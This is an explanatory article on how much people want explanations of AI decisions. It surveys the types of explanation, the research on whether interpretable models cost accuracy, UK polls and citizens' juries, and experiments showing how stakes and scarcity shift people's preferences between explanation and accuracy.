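# How much people want explanations from AI, and why it varies

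## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and what it means to want one

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, given to a person, of why an AI system produced a particular output or how the system generally works. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such systems to score loan applicants, read scans, sort job applications and estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning the people who use or oversee them cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Researchers in a field usually called explainable AI build tools to compensate for this opacity.

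Fewer studies measure how much people want explanations. When pollsters ask whether AI decisions should come with an explanation, nearly everyone says yes. When people have to give up some accuracy to get one (the share of outputs that are correct, or whatever measure of correctness a study uses), their answers vary with what the system is for, how much it can help or harm, which country they live in and how the researcher words the question. Some of this variation probably arises because people use the word "explanation" for several different things.

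### Four answers to a refused applicant

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and she asks for an explanation. The bank's scoring system, trained on the records of past borrowers, put her chance of default at 23%, and the bank lends only when that figure is below 15%.

The bank could give her the reasons for this one decision: her debts are high for her income, and she paid two bills late last year. US credit rules already require lenders to disclose their principal reasons for a refusal (Broniatowski, 2021, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). The reasons can also come as numbers. A popular method called SHAP starts from a baseline, such as an average applicant's 9% chance of default, and divides the difference between that baseline and her score among the factors in her application. Her debts might add 8 percentage points, the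 late payments 5 and her short time in her job 1, bringing her chance of default to 23%.

Or the bank could tell her what would have changed the outcome. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Their stock example is a refused loan, where the applicant is told she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This helps her more with her next application than a list of reasons would, but it leaves out any problems with her application that she would not need to fix. The computer scientist Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the smallest change may differ from one person to the next. One applicant might save $1,000 in a month, while another could not save it at all.

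A third possibility is a description of how the system works in general: which facts it uses, how much each one counts, and where the bank sets the cut-off. This description is the same for every applicant. She (or a journalist) could learn from it that the system uses postcodes, but if the system is at all complicated, she could not learn why she in particular missed the cut-off.

Finally, the bank could offer evidence that the system works well, such as how many past borrowers who scored between 20% and 25% defaulted, and whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Strictly speaking, this isn't an explanation, because it doesn't show why the system reached its decision. But it may help an applicant who asks "how do I know this is right?" more than the other three options would. A survey question that just uses the word "explained" doesn't distinguish this applicant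 from one who wants reasons.

Broniatowski also distinguishes describing the mechanism behind an output from telling users what the output means for them. In his example, a car's "check engine" light comes on because of an irregularity in the fuel flow, and it means the driver should go to a mechanic. He argues that detailed accounts of mechanism mostly suit technical people, who have the background to use them.

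### Where explanations come from

Some systems are simple enough to read. A traditional credit scorecard adds points for income and subtracts points for each late payment, and anyone can work out the total. Rudin, who calls such systems "interpretable", gives a three-line example from criminal justice: predict a new arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences, and otherwise predict none. On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. When a system is readable, the system itself is the explanation. But even a simple type of system can grow too large to read, as a decision tree does when it has two hundred conditions instead of five.

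Other systems need a separate method to explain them afterwards. XGBoost, a standard tool for credit scoring, adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, too many for a person to follow. SHAP and similar methods estimate how much each fact contributed to the result. Rudin objects that such an approximation cannot be fully faithful, meaning that it cannot always show what actually drove the output, because if it could, the bank could discard the original model and use the explanation instead.

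Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a third source, since they can write explanations of their own decisions. A model asked why it advised refusing the loan will produce a fluent paragraph about debts and late payments, at whatever length the reader likes. It generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reasons match the computation behind the advice. Some models write out their working before they answer. They use that text to produce the answer, so it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but the answer can still depend on things the working leaves out.

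### Who wants an explanation, and what for

The applicant is an "affected person" in this literature, meaning the person the decision is about. Many others have a stake in the same refusal, and they want different things from an explanation of it.

| Stakeholder | Purpose | What would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Understanding the refusal; contesting it if a fact is wrong; learning how to qualify | Reasons for the decision; what would have changed it |
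| Loan officer who uses the score | Judging when to override it | Reasons for the decision; what the system ignores |
| Bank that deploys the system | Checking for error; answering for its refusals | How the system works in general; evidence that it works |
| Firm that built the system | Finding and repairing faults | A detailed account of the mechanism |
| Regulator | Checking for bias; assigning responsibility | General workings; error rates by group |

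The loan officer's row is easy to underrate. Judges who use COMPAS have a similar need. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but many may not know this. They need to know what the system leaves out, and a list of the reasons behind one score wouldn't include that.

The same person can also need different explanations for different purposes. If the bank has mixed up the applicant's file with somebody else's, she needs to see the facts it used, and advice on reducing her debts won't help. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) complained that most explanation methods were developed without a particular user or use in mind, and listed uses in public policy, each with its own users and goals. Most survey questions also omit the purpose, so respondents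 who are asked whether they want an explanation have to imagine what it would be for.

### Whether explanation costs accuracy

Many studies in this field ask people to choose between a more accurate system and one that provides explanations for its decisions. Researchers disagree about whether anyone really faces that choice.

Some argue that readability conflicts with accuracy because a readable system has to keep to a simple form. An additive model, for example, works out a separate contribution for each fact and then sums them. A late payment may be a bad sign in someone with a one-year credit history and mean next to nothing in someone with twenty years of prompt repayment, but a purely additive model has to count it equally against both. An opaque model can learn how the two facts combine. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models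 fall behind on data in which many facts interact, although they remain competitive on ordinary tables, particularly small ones. In *Algorithmic Explainability* (2023), the legal scholars Babic and Cohen accept that a readable system will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine for instance. They would rather accept that loss openly than rely on explanations added afterwards, which they call "fool's gold".

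Rudin shares their low opinion of those explanations but denies that readable models are generally less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of incomes and payment dates, rather than the raw pixels of a scan. People who quote it often make it sound broader. Some of her evidence comes from a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. By her account, readable models did just as well, and an additive model from her own group won a prize. She expects this result more generally because a finite set of records usually allows many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. If this set of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large, it probably includes a simple one. That is a reason to look for a simple model,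 but she presents it as a suspicion about what happens in practice, not a proof.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability. They trained three opaque and four readable types of model on two public datasets, one for spotting Portuguese school students at risk of failing and one for picking out expensive houses in King County, Washington, for tax inspection. On the overall share of correct predictions, the best opaque model beat the best readable one by less than one percentage point in both cases. But inspectors can visit only a quarter of the houses, so the tax office cares about how many of the houses a model ranks in the top quarter are actually expensive. The gap was wider on that measure, with the best opaque model scoring 85% and the best readable one 78%. On the student data, the two tied.

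The same team then tested how well people understood the models, with 168 participants from education and 168 from property. Participants tried to predict a model's output for a given student or house and name the feature that most affected it. They did no better with the readable models than with the opaque ones, and they found the readable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree simply picked the feature at the top. Bell and colleagues suggest that an opaque model may therefore be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. This slightly overstates their results, because the opaque model their participants saw was a random forest, which was no more precise than the decision tree on the housing data. The seven-point lead belonged to XGBoost, which the user test did not include. Predicting what a system will do is also a different skill from knowing why it did it, which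 is what the refused applicant asked about.

Later comparisons on tabular data have mostly supported Rudin, as long as the opaque model is of an older kind. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes point scores that can be added up by hand and that came close to XGBoost's performance on many tasks.

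The opaque competitors have since improved. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained on many tables in advance, which can then make predictions on a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of them, ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets. For each method, it gives the average share of the error that would disappear if the best method for each dataset were used instead. The figure is 18% for XGBoost and 21% for a leading readable additive model, so the two are still close on the comparison Rudin had in mind. It is 3 to 4% for the two foundation models at the top of the ranking and 11% for TabAbax itself. These are shares of each method's error, so if the additive model got ten loans in a hundred wrong, a 21% cut would leave about eight wrong, which a lender would still notice.

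The choice of readable model matters at least as much. Linear models stand at 35% in the same ranking, much further behind the additive model than the additive model is behind XGBoost, so comparing the best opaque system with a linear one can make the trade-off look large. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking among them for yes-or-no problems such as predicting default, so a bank would have to try several to find the right one.

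Some of the new accuracy may be achievable in a form people can inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) rebuilt the last step of such a network so that each prediction is a weighted average of known past outcomes. The resulting model matched existing foundation models on 55 datasets. With such a model, the bank could show our applicant which earlier borrowers her score is based on, but not why the network treats them as similar to her, because the layers that determine this are as opaque as before.

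*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) tests a lending model that adds an opaque correction to a standard scorecard. On Taiwanese credit data, the scorecard alone had about a 0.72 chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, where 0.5 is guessing. XGBoost and the hybrid both reached about 0.78. The hybrid thus recovered the accuracy lost by using the scorecard alone, but the readable part supplied nine-tenths or more of the prediction for only 6% of borrowers. On East African data, with bank-account ownership standing in for creditworthiness, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction that relied heavily on the opaque part, and people with little schooling were 32 points more likely than those with more. If those patterns carry over to actual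 loans, the applicants who most need a usable explanation would be the least likely to get one.

When a survey asks people to choose between an opaque system that is 95% accurate and an explainable one that is 80% accurate, their answers tell us what they would choose given that 15-point difference. The real difference may be close to zero or several points, depending on the data, the models and the measure.

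### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what people say they want or would choose in a hypothetical case, while a revealed preference is what their actual choices show they want, especially when a choice takes time or money. The applicant may sincerely tell a pollster that every refusal should come with reasons, then leave the bank's letter unopened. She might still want reasons but expect none from this letter because the previous one was boilerplate.

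Researchers measure demand for explanations in six main ways, and only the last of them observes revealed preference directly.

- A poll asks a sample of the public whether, for instance, banks should have to explain automated refusals; saying yes costs nothing.
- A citizens' jury gives a small group of people time and expert witnesses, then asks for their conclusions and their reasons.
- A rating study has people score a system or an explanation for qualities such as fairness, usefulness or trustworthiness.
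- A forced trade-off makes people pick between more accuracy and more explanation, as Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, did with 468 participants who played the part of an organisation selecting a system.
- A choice experiment, also called conjoint analysis, has people choose again and again between options that differ in several features at once, such as accuracy, explanation, speed and human review, so that the researcher can estimate the weight of each.
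- A study of observed behaviour puts explanations within reach of people who have a task to do or money to lose, and records whether they open them, how long they spend on them and what they will pay.

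## Opinion polls and citizens' juries in Britain

Researchers in Britain have used both opinion polls and citizens' juries to ask nearly the same question, whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. In the polls, only about one person in ten put accuracy first. In the juries, about nine in ten chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and allocating kidneys, even though it gave no explanation. But when the same jurors considered job applications and minor crimes, no more than a quarter chose the most accurate system.

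### The polls

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute ran the first poll, *How do people feel about AI?*, in November and December 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect society, and the Turing is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain from a panel that the polling company Kantar had recruited at random.

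Respondents read a short preamble, which said that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how they reached a decision. They then chose the statement closest to their own opinion. Two years later, 3,513 UK adults answered the same question for a second report with the same title, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*

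| Statement, slightly reworded | 2022/23 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Making the most accurate AI decision is more important than providing an explanation | 10% | 8% |
| AI should give an explanation in some circumstances, even if that makes the decision less accurate | 26% | up to 30% |
| AI should always give an explanation, even if that makes all AI decisions less accurate | 22% | about 25% |
| People rather than computers should always decide, and should be able to explain their decisions to those affected | 31% | 37% |

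In the first poll, the remaining 11% gave no opinion. Two of the later figures are estimates. According to the second report, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision. This total seems to include the 37% who wanted humans to decide, which would leave 25% for "always" and 30% for "in some circumstances" and "don't know" combined.

Support for human decisions may not have risen. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the second survey, gives the figure as 31%, the same as two years before. If 37% is right, chance is unlikely to explain a six-point rise in samples this size. But the second poll used a different panel, included Northern Ireland and asked about a different list of AI uses. The share putting accuracy first barely changed, even though ChatGPT came out during the first poll and 40% of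 the public had used that kind of chatbot by the second.

Answers differed clearly by age in both polls. In 2022/23, "in some circumstances" was the most popular answer among people aged 18 to 44, while those aged 45 and over most often wanted humans to decide. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute describe the human option as the least popular among 18- to 24-year-olds. In the second poll, "in some circumstances" was the most popular answer among people under 35, and human decisions were the most popular among those aged 55 and over. The institutes interpret this as showing that older people care more about explanations. It could equally mean that older people are less willing to let a computer decide, with or without an explanation.

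The poll results don't show which of these readings is right, because the statement about humans combines the opinion that people should make decisions with the opinion that whoever makes a decision should be able to explain it. Respondents who object to machines making decisions but don't particularly care about explanations have no other statement to choose. Such respondents may be common, since 63% of people in the second poll were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. The statement also doesn't mention any loss of accuracy, although the preamble suggests that humans may be slower and less accurate.

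If we leave out the people who chose that statement or gave no opinion, 58% of the 2022/23 sample remains. Of those, 17% put accuracy first, 45% wanted an explanation in some circumstances and 38% always wanted one. So accuracy still comes last. But the institutes' conclusion that the public value explainability over accuracy depends on counting everyone who said "in some circumstances" as favouring explanation, when those people would presumably put accuracy first in other circumstances.

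The question doesn't specify those circumstances, such as what the AI is deciding or how much less accurate it would be if it had to explain its decisions. The second survey had already covered cancer scans, welfare claims, loans, policing and driverless cars, so one respondent may have been thinking of a tumour and another of a benefit payment. "Less accurate" could mean one more mistake in a thousand decisions or one more in five.

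Answers to other questions in the second poll suggest that concern about transparency depends on what the AI is used for. When respondents picked their concerns about particular uses, 41% chose a lack of transparency in decision-making for systems that assess cancer risk from a scan, compared with 54% for loans and 54% for welfare claims. The figure for driverless cars was 57%, so the lower figure for cancer scans isn't simply because lives are at risk.

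### The juries

The juries met in February 2019, before either poll. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wanted evidence for its guidance on explaining AI decisions, so it commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research centre in Manchester. Juries of 18 people each sat in Coventry and Manchester. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes and the jurors' reasons.

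The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They picked 36 who roughly matched the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid each £500 plus expenses. They also matched jurors on their attitude to automation, by asking applicants how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as systems become more accurate. Of the chosen jurors, 64% were not very or not at all comfortable, the same share as in a national survey of 2,074 adults, so they were no keener on AI than the public when they arrived.

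During the first two days, a statistician described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and a lawyer went through data protection law. A computer scientist then argued for putting accuracy first and a professor of robot ethics argued for explanations. Jurors spent the next two days on four cases:

- **Stroke.** A system compares a patient's symptoms, history and brain scans with those of earlier patients to diagnose a stroke. Specialists do this well but aren't always available, so emergency doctors often do it less accurately.
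- **Kidney transplants.** A system sorts waiting patients by their risk of rejecting a new kidney and gives priority only to those at low risk.
- **Recruitment.** A company's system offers interviews to the applicants most likely to become high performers, going by data on its existing staff.
- **Criminal justice.** A system decides which people charged with minor offences will get a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court.

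The jurors could choose among the same three systems in every case. As van der Veer and colleagues describe them, an expert system follows rules written by specialists, can explain its decisions fully and is right 75% of the time, which is worse than a human expert. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, is right 85% of the time, about as often as a human expert. It can identify which facts matter but not how they affect the decision. A deep neural network is right 95% of the time but can't explain its decisions. After hearing about a case and discussing it in small groups, each juror voted anonymously.

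| | Stroke | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
| *Said an explanation was very or fairly important* | *10 (28%)* | *13 (36%)* | *24 (67%)* | *26 (72%)* |

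The bottom row comes from a separate question about how important it is for the individual to receive an explanation. In the kidney case, 13 jurors said it was important, but only three voted for a system that would provide one. At least ten jurors therefore thought an explanation mattered but gave it up for accuracy. A pollster who asked only about importance would have correctly counted them as wanting explanations, but missed that they wanted accuracy more.

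The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment. The Manchester jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the partial explanation. Most of the votes that gave this compromise its overall majority therefore came from Coventry.

### What the jurors had in mind

In the medical cases, jurors mostly talked about results. They said a more accurate system would save lives, waste fewer kidneys and free doctors for other work. One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came out.

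The jurors also considered what a person could do with an explanation. According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report*, they thought it would be of limited use to patients because "the factors are not changeable". But they thought a rejected job applicant could work on her skills, and an offender could learn what to address in rehabilitation. Either could also challenge a wrong or biased decision. These jurors wanted something close to the counterfactual explanation that would help a refused borrower with her next application.

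The recruitment vote fits this reasoning less well than it seems to. Most jurors chose the random forest, which could show applicants which facts mattered but not how they mattered. One drawback jurors listed was that applicants might learn they had missed the essential criteria without learning which ones. The medical cases don't fit perfectly either, because the few jurors who voted for a partial explanation thought it might help patients avoid a second stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney.

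Jurors' views also depended on whether humans normally explain the same kind of decision. They said stroke patients don't usually ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis, so they saw little reason for an AI to explain its diagnosis unprompted. Only one of the 36 jurors thought AI should explain its decisions in situations where a human normally wouldn't. Most wanted the AI's explanation to resemble a human one in situations where a human would give one. If people generally think this way, demand for explanations will partly depend on what each profession already does, whether or not that practice is good.

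Some jurors also seem to have doubted the accuracy figures for the non-medical cases. A brain scan can show whether a patient had a stroke, but in the recruitment case jurors weren't convinced there was a single best person for a job. In the criminal justice case, one juror said that accuracy mattered less because the data were "so subjective anyway", and another didn't believe AI could detect anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. These jurors didn't think they were giving up 95% accuracy by voting against the neural network, because they didn't believe it would really be that accurate.

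Jurors worried about bias in the same cases, hiring and policing, where records reflect the judgements of earlier employers and police officers. Van der Veer and colleagues report that jurors saw explanations as a way to spot and correct unfair patterns. A few instead thought an AI system would remove the bias of individual officers. Nobody raised bias in the stroke case, but in the kidney case one juror pointed out that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

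Jurors who voted for the neural network in medicine still expected a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions. Some asked who would be responsible if the network made a fatal mistake. One feared that doctors would get used to a machine that was nearly always right and follow it even when it was wrong, particularly if it gave no reasons.

The RSA, a London charity, also found similar differences between fields when it held citizens' juries on AI in criminal justice, healthcare and recruitment. *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that the worry about explainability came up in the recruitment discussions, along with a call for outside auditors. In criminal justice, participants wanted human oversight of police decisions to stop and search people, and in healthcare they were more concerned that AI would lack empathy.

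### Why the polls and the juries disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the question was asked. The jurors chose a system for one case at a time, while poll respondents chose a rule for all AI decisions. Someone who wanted the neural network for strokes and a full explanation for offenders would have had to answer "in some circumstances" in the poll, and the institutes would have counted that as a preference for explanation. When the jurors answered general questions on their last day, most said that the importance of explanations depends on context. The institutes' 2023 report nevertheless cites the 2019 juries as finding that people prioritise explainability over accuracy, which is the reverse of what the jurors chose in the medical cases.

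But the wording doesn't explain the whole difference. According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, no juror concluded that AI should provide an explanation in every context. In the first poll, 22% of people chose "always", and at that rate about eight of the 36 jurors would have done so.

The jurors also had to choose among three AI systems and couldn't vote for a human decision-maker, the most popular choice in both polls. A newer poll suggests that this matters even in medicine. Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) asked 3,727 people aged 16 and over how the NHS should triage patients, or decide how urgently each one needs care. To save time and money, 38% wanted AI tools to help, even if a human might not assess the patient at first. But 52% preferred that humans do the triage, even if it took longer and cost more. So the jurors' votes for an unexplained system may show which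 AI people would choose for a hospital that has already decided to use one, but not whether they would want the hospital to use AI.

Ipsos did not ask about explanations, and the cost in its question was time and money, not accuracy. Still, it named both a field and a cost, and age then made little difference: support for AI triage ranged only from 35% to 41% across seven age groups. Income mattered far more, with 29% in favour in households on less than £26,000 a year and 56% in those on £100,000 or more. The large age differences in the earlier polls may therefore have more to do with how people of different ages picture "AI decisions" in general than with what they would choose in a particular case. (The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults again in late 2025, but Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes that survey as dealing only with regulation.)

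The jurors also knew exactly how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, whereas the poll's wording was only "less accurate". Choosing the expert system over the neural network meant going from five wrong decisions in a hundred to 25, which was worse than a human expert. Van der Veer and colleagues chose these figures to make the options clear, not to match real systems, and a 20-point gap is much larger than the differences between readable and opaque models on most tabular data. With a smaller gap, more jurors might well have chosen explanation in the medical cases. But the size of the gap can't be why the same jurors voted differently on strokes and crime, because the figures were identical in all four cases.

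The "no explanation" option was just as artificial, because developers can add an after-the-fact explanation to a neural network, even if it isn't fully faithful, and a hospital can publish evidence that the network works. The jurors couldn't choose either of these. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) reanalysed the juries' findings and argued that what the official report presents as a clear preference for accuracy in some settings looks different if we allow for ambivalence and for other forms of explanation. For example, at least ten jurors thought an explanation was important for kidney patients but voted against it. Some of them might have been satisfied with test results, or with an explanation a week after the operation.

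The evidence jurors heard may also have pushed them in one direction. The general witnesses were balanced, with one speaker for each side, but those for the individual cases weren't. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could speak for the people the decisions affect. In the other two cases, they heard from a recruiter and from criminal justice staff, who would use the systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the cases harder to compare. It is hard to say which way it tilted the votes. A patient waiting for a kidney is a persuasive advocate for accuracy, but a rejected job applicant would probably have argued harder for explanations than the recruiter did.

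The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute also acknowledge that their questions may have led jurors to identify with the majority who would get a correct decision. When the ICO showed the results to people from industry, some doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. The lottery comparison illustrates the problem, since it is only about the winner. A patient whom the system rates as high-risk, and who watches others move ahead on the waiting list, is in much the same position as a refused loan applicant and might like to know why. The organisers also concede that they may have overemphasised the accuracy of some systems and said too little about their robustness.

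Critics of citizens' juries see such problems as inherent in the method. For *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) ran a one-day jury of 12 people on data-driven systems. Two of the three researchers served as its experts and the third as its facilitator. They concluded that experts and facilitators always shape what a jury decides, however neutral they try to be, and cited the ICO's own doubts about the 2019 juries. They would still keep the method, and they value how it lets people reach a view together. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) studied a jury of about 20 Brussels residents who discussed an AI system for sharing out electricity during shortages. The jury gave non-experts a real hearing, but its format limited the problems they could raise. The 2019 juries were even more limited, because their members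 had to pick one of three systems and couldn't reject them all.

Even with only 36 jurors, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between medicine and the other cases. If the jurors had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would put support for the neural network between 71% and 94% for strokes and between 12% and 38% for criminal justice. The true uncertainty is greater because people who deliberate together influence one another, as Coventry's near-agreement on recruitment suggests. With only two juries, little can be concluded from the difference between recruitment and criminal justice.

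A bigger problem is that there were only four cases, and the medical ones differed from the others in several ways. The threat to life was greater, the data seemed more objective, jurors suspected less bias, and the affected person could do less with an explanation. Urgency is probably not the main reason for the different votes, because jurors saw speed as less critical for kidney transplants than for stroke diagnosis but voted the same way on both. We can't tell from the votes which of the other differences mattered.

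The published results cannot show whether deliberation changed anyone's mind about the three systems, because they include no vote from before the evidence began and no comparison group that voted without hearing it. The jurors might have chosen the neural network for stroke patients on the first morning if given the same case and figures. They did feel that they had learned a lot. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from a health research centre in Manchester, describes early fears about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over, which gave way to a more favourable view as jurors realised how widely people already used AI. One Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped to run the juries, that AI had been "absolutely unfamiliar and daunting" and that they now felt like quite an expert.

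## Experiments that vary the stakes and force a choice with accuracy

The British jurors chose accuracy for stroke patients and leaned towards explanation for offenders, but the cases differed in so many ways that we can't tell from the votes which difference mattered. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven online studies with 2,475 participants in the US and the UK. Several of the studies kept the case the same and changed one thing about it, to study the effects of stakes (how much a decision can help or harm people) and scarcity (whether the decision allocates something in short supply).

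Their main result was that higher stakes made people say it was more important for an AI system to be explainable, but also made them more willing to give up some explanation when the alternative was to give up some accuracy.

### Ratings across twenty uses of AI

For the first study, in April 2019, Nussberger and colleagues recruited 170 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read about twenty real uses of AI, such as reviewing parole, reporting political news and organising photographs. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for each system to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". "Explainable" meant that the decision could be put in non-technical terms. The question did not mention any drawback to explainability.

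The median rating was 4, one step above "moderately important". Parole reviews had a median of 5, and the spread of their ratings was so narrow that at least three-quarters of raters must have given the top mark. The median was 3 for political news and 2 for organising photographs.

Half the participants read about systems that make recommendations to a person, and the other half read about systems that decide on a person's behalf. The median was 4 in both groups. People therefore seem to want an explanation even when a human makes the final decision, although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

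Once the answers were in, two of the researchers sorted the uses by stakes and scarcity. Ratings rose with both. The odds of a higher rating were about 24 times greater for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. (The published odds ratio is 3.18, but the confidence intervals around it only make sense if that figure is a logarithm.)

In January 2021 the team repeated the study with 258 people in the US and 246 in the UK. This time they asked how important it was for the AI to be "understandable", and nine people who didn't know the hypotheses did the sorting. The average rating was 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK. High-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones in both countries, and uses that involved scarcity scored almost 0.6 points above those that didn't. The samples matched each country's population on age, sex and ethnicity, but not on education. About two-thirds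 of the Americans had at least a four-year degree.

Comparing parole with photographs has the same weakness as comparing strokes with crime, because parole and photographs differ in much more than their stakes. Scarcity was also hard to separate from stakes, because almost every use that involved scarcity was high-stakes and none was low-stakes.

### Changing the stakes within a single case

In the next experiment, Nussberger and colleagues varied stakes and scarcity separately. They used five decisions: who gets a vaccine, which hurricane victims get help first, which insurance claims to review, whom to hire, and which standby passengers get a seat. They wrote four versions of each, combining low or high stakes with low or high scarcity. In the vaccine case, they varied how dangerous the flu was and how much vaccine was available. All 84 participants rated all four versions of every decision.

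High stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points on the five-point scale, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The two effects added together, so people rated an explanation about 1.3 points more important when the flu was deadly and the vaccine scarce than when the flu was mild and the vaccine plentiful. The pattern was similar for all five decisions.

This is much better evidence that stakes and scarcity themselves matter, but it comes from a small, selected group. The researchers excluded another 36 people who had failed the comprehension questions twice. The remaining participants saw the four versions one after another, so they almost certainly noticed what had changed.

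Nussberger and colleagues think scarcity matters because people want to check that whoever is sharing out the vaccine is doing it fairly. They mention a case from the Covid-19 pandemic in which administrators got vaccine doses before frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. An explanation would have helped the health workers see who was responsible for the rule, whether or not it helped them get a dose.

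For all these questions, the team told participants to assume the AI was accurate, without saying how accurate. So the team asked another 261 Americans about the same five decisions, with separate ratings for systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. People cared slightly less about explanations for the more accurate systems, but the average rating stayed above 3.7 at every level.

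That stability is a little surprising. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, they should want them much less from a system that makes ten mistakes in a hundred than from one that makes forty. They may want explanations for other reasons, such as fairness or curiosity, or they may have paid little attention to the percentages, since their choice on one slider didn't limit their choices on the others.

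### Making people give something up

Participants in the last two studies did not have that freedom. They learned that more accurate systems are often less explainable, then marked their preference on a single slider. It ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable".

In the first of these studies, 112 people rated the same five decisions in all four versions. Their answers clearly favoured accuracy on average, with a mean of −0.36 on a scale where zero was the midpoint and negative numbers favoured accuracy. But the answers varied widely, and if they roughly followed a bell curve, about 40% of them favoured explanation.

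High stakes moved the average a further 0.42 towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.30. These figures imply that people were close to indifferent when neither stakes nor scarcity was high.

So the same changes that made people want explanations more also made them readier to give them up. There is no contradiction here if high stakes make both things more valuable but raise the value of accuracy faster. Suppose a woman is choosing between two systems for allocating flu vaccine. One explains its decisions, and the other doesn't but makes fewer mistakes. We can give made-up scores to what each advantage is worth to her:

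| | Value of the explanation | Value of the extra accuracy | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild flu | 3 | 3 | No preference |
| Deadly flu | 5 | 8 | The more accurate system |

If a researcher asks her only about explanations, she will say they matter more when the flu is deadly, because their value to her has risen from 3 to 5. But if she has to choose between an explanation and extra accuracy, she will choose the accuracy, because its value has risen from 3 to 8. She would still be undecided if the value of the accuracy had also risen only to 5.

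The example also shows why neither kind of question can replace the other. An importance rating measures only how much someone values an explanation, and a forced choice shows only whether they value it more than accuracy. A person who chooses the accurate system for a deadly flu may want an explanation more than someone who chooses the explainable system for a mild flu.

Nussberger and colleagues find the pattern worrying. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people accept without understanding them. For example, a drug may work well even though nobody knows how, then cause harm when a doctor combines it with another drug. Participants in their study were most willing to accept such answers when an unexpected failure would do the most damage.

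### How solid the result is

The first slider study shared a problem with the experiment before it, because participants saw every version and could easily compare them. In the second, each of 1,344 Americans saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The average answer was about the same as before, at −0.32, but stakes and scarcity had smaller effects. High stakes moved answers 0.28 towards accuracy instead of 0.42, and scarcity moved them 0.15 instead of 0.30.

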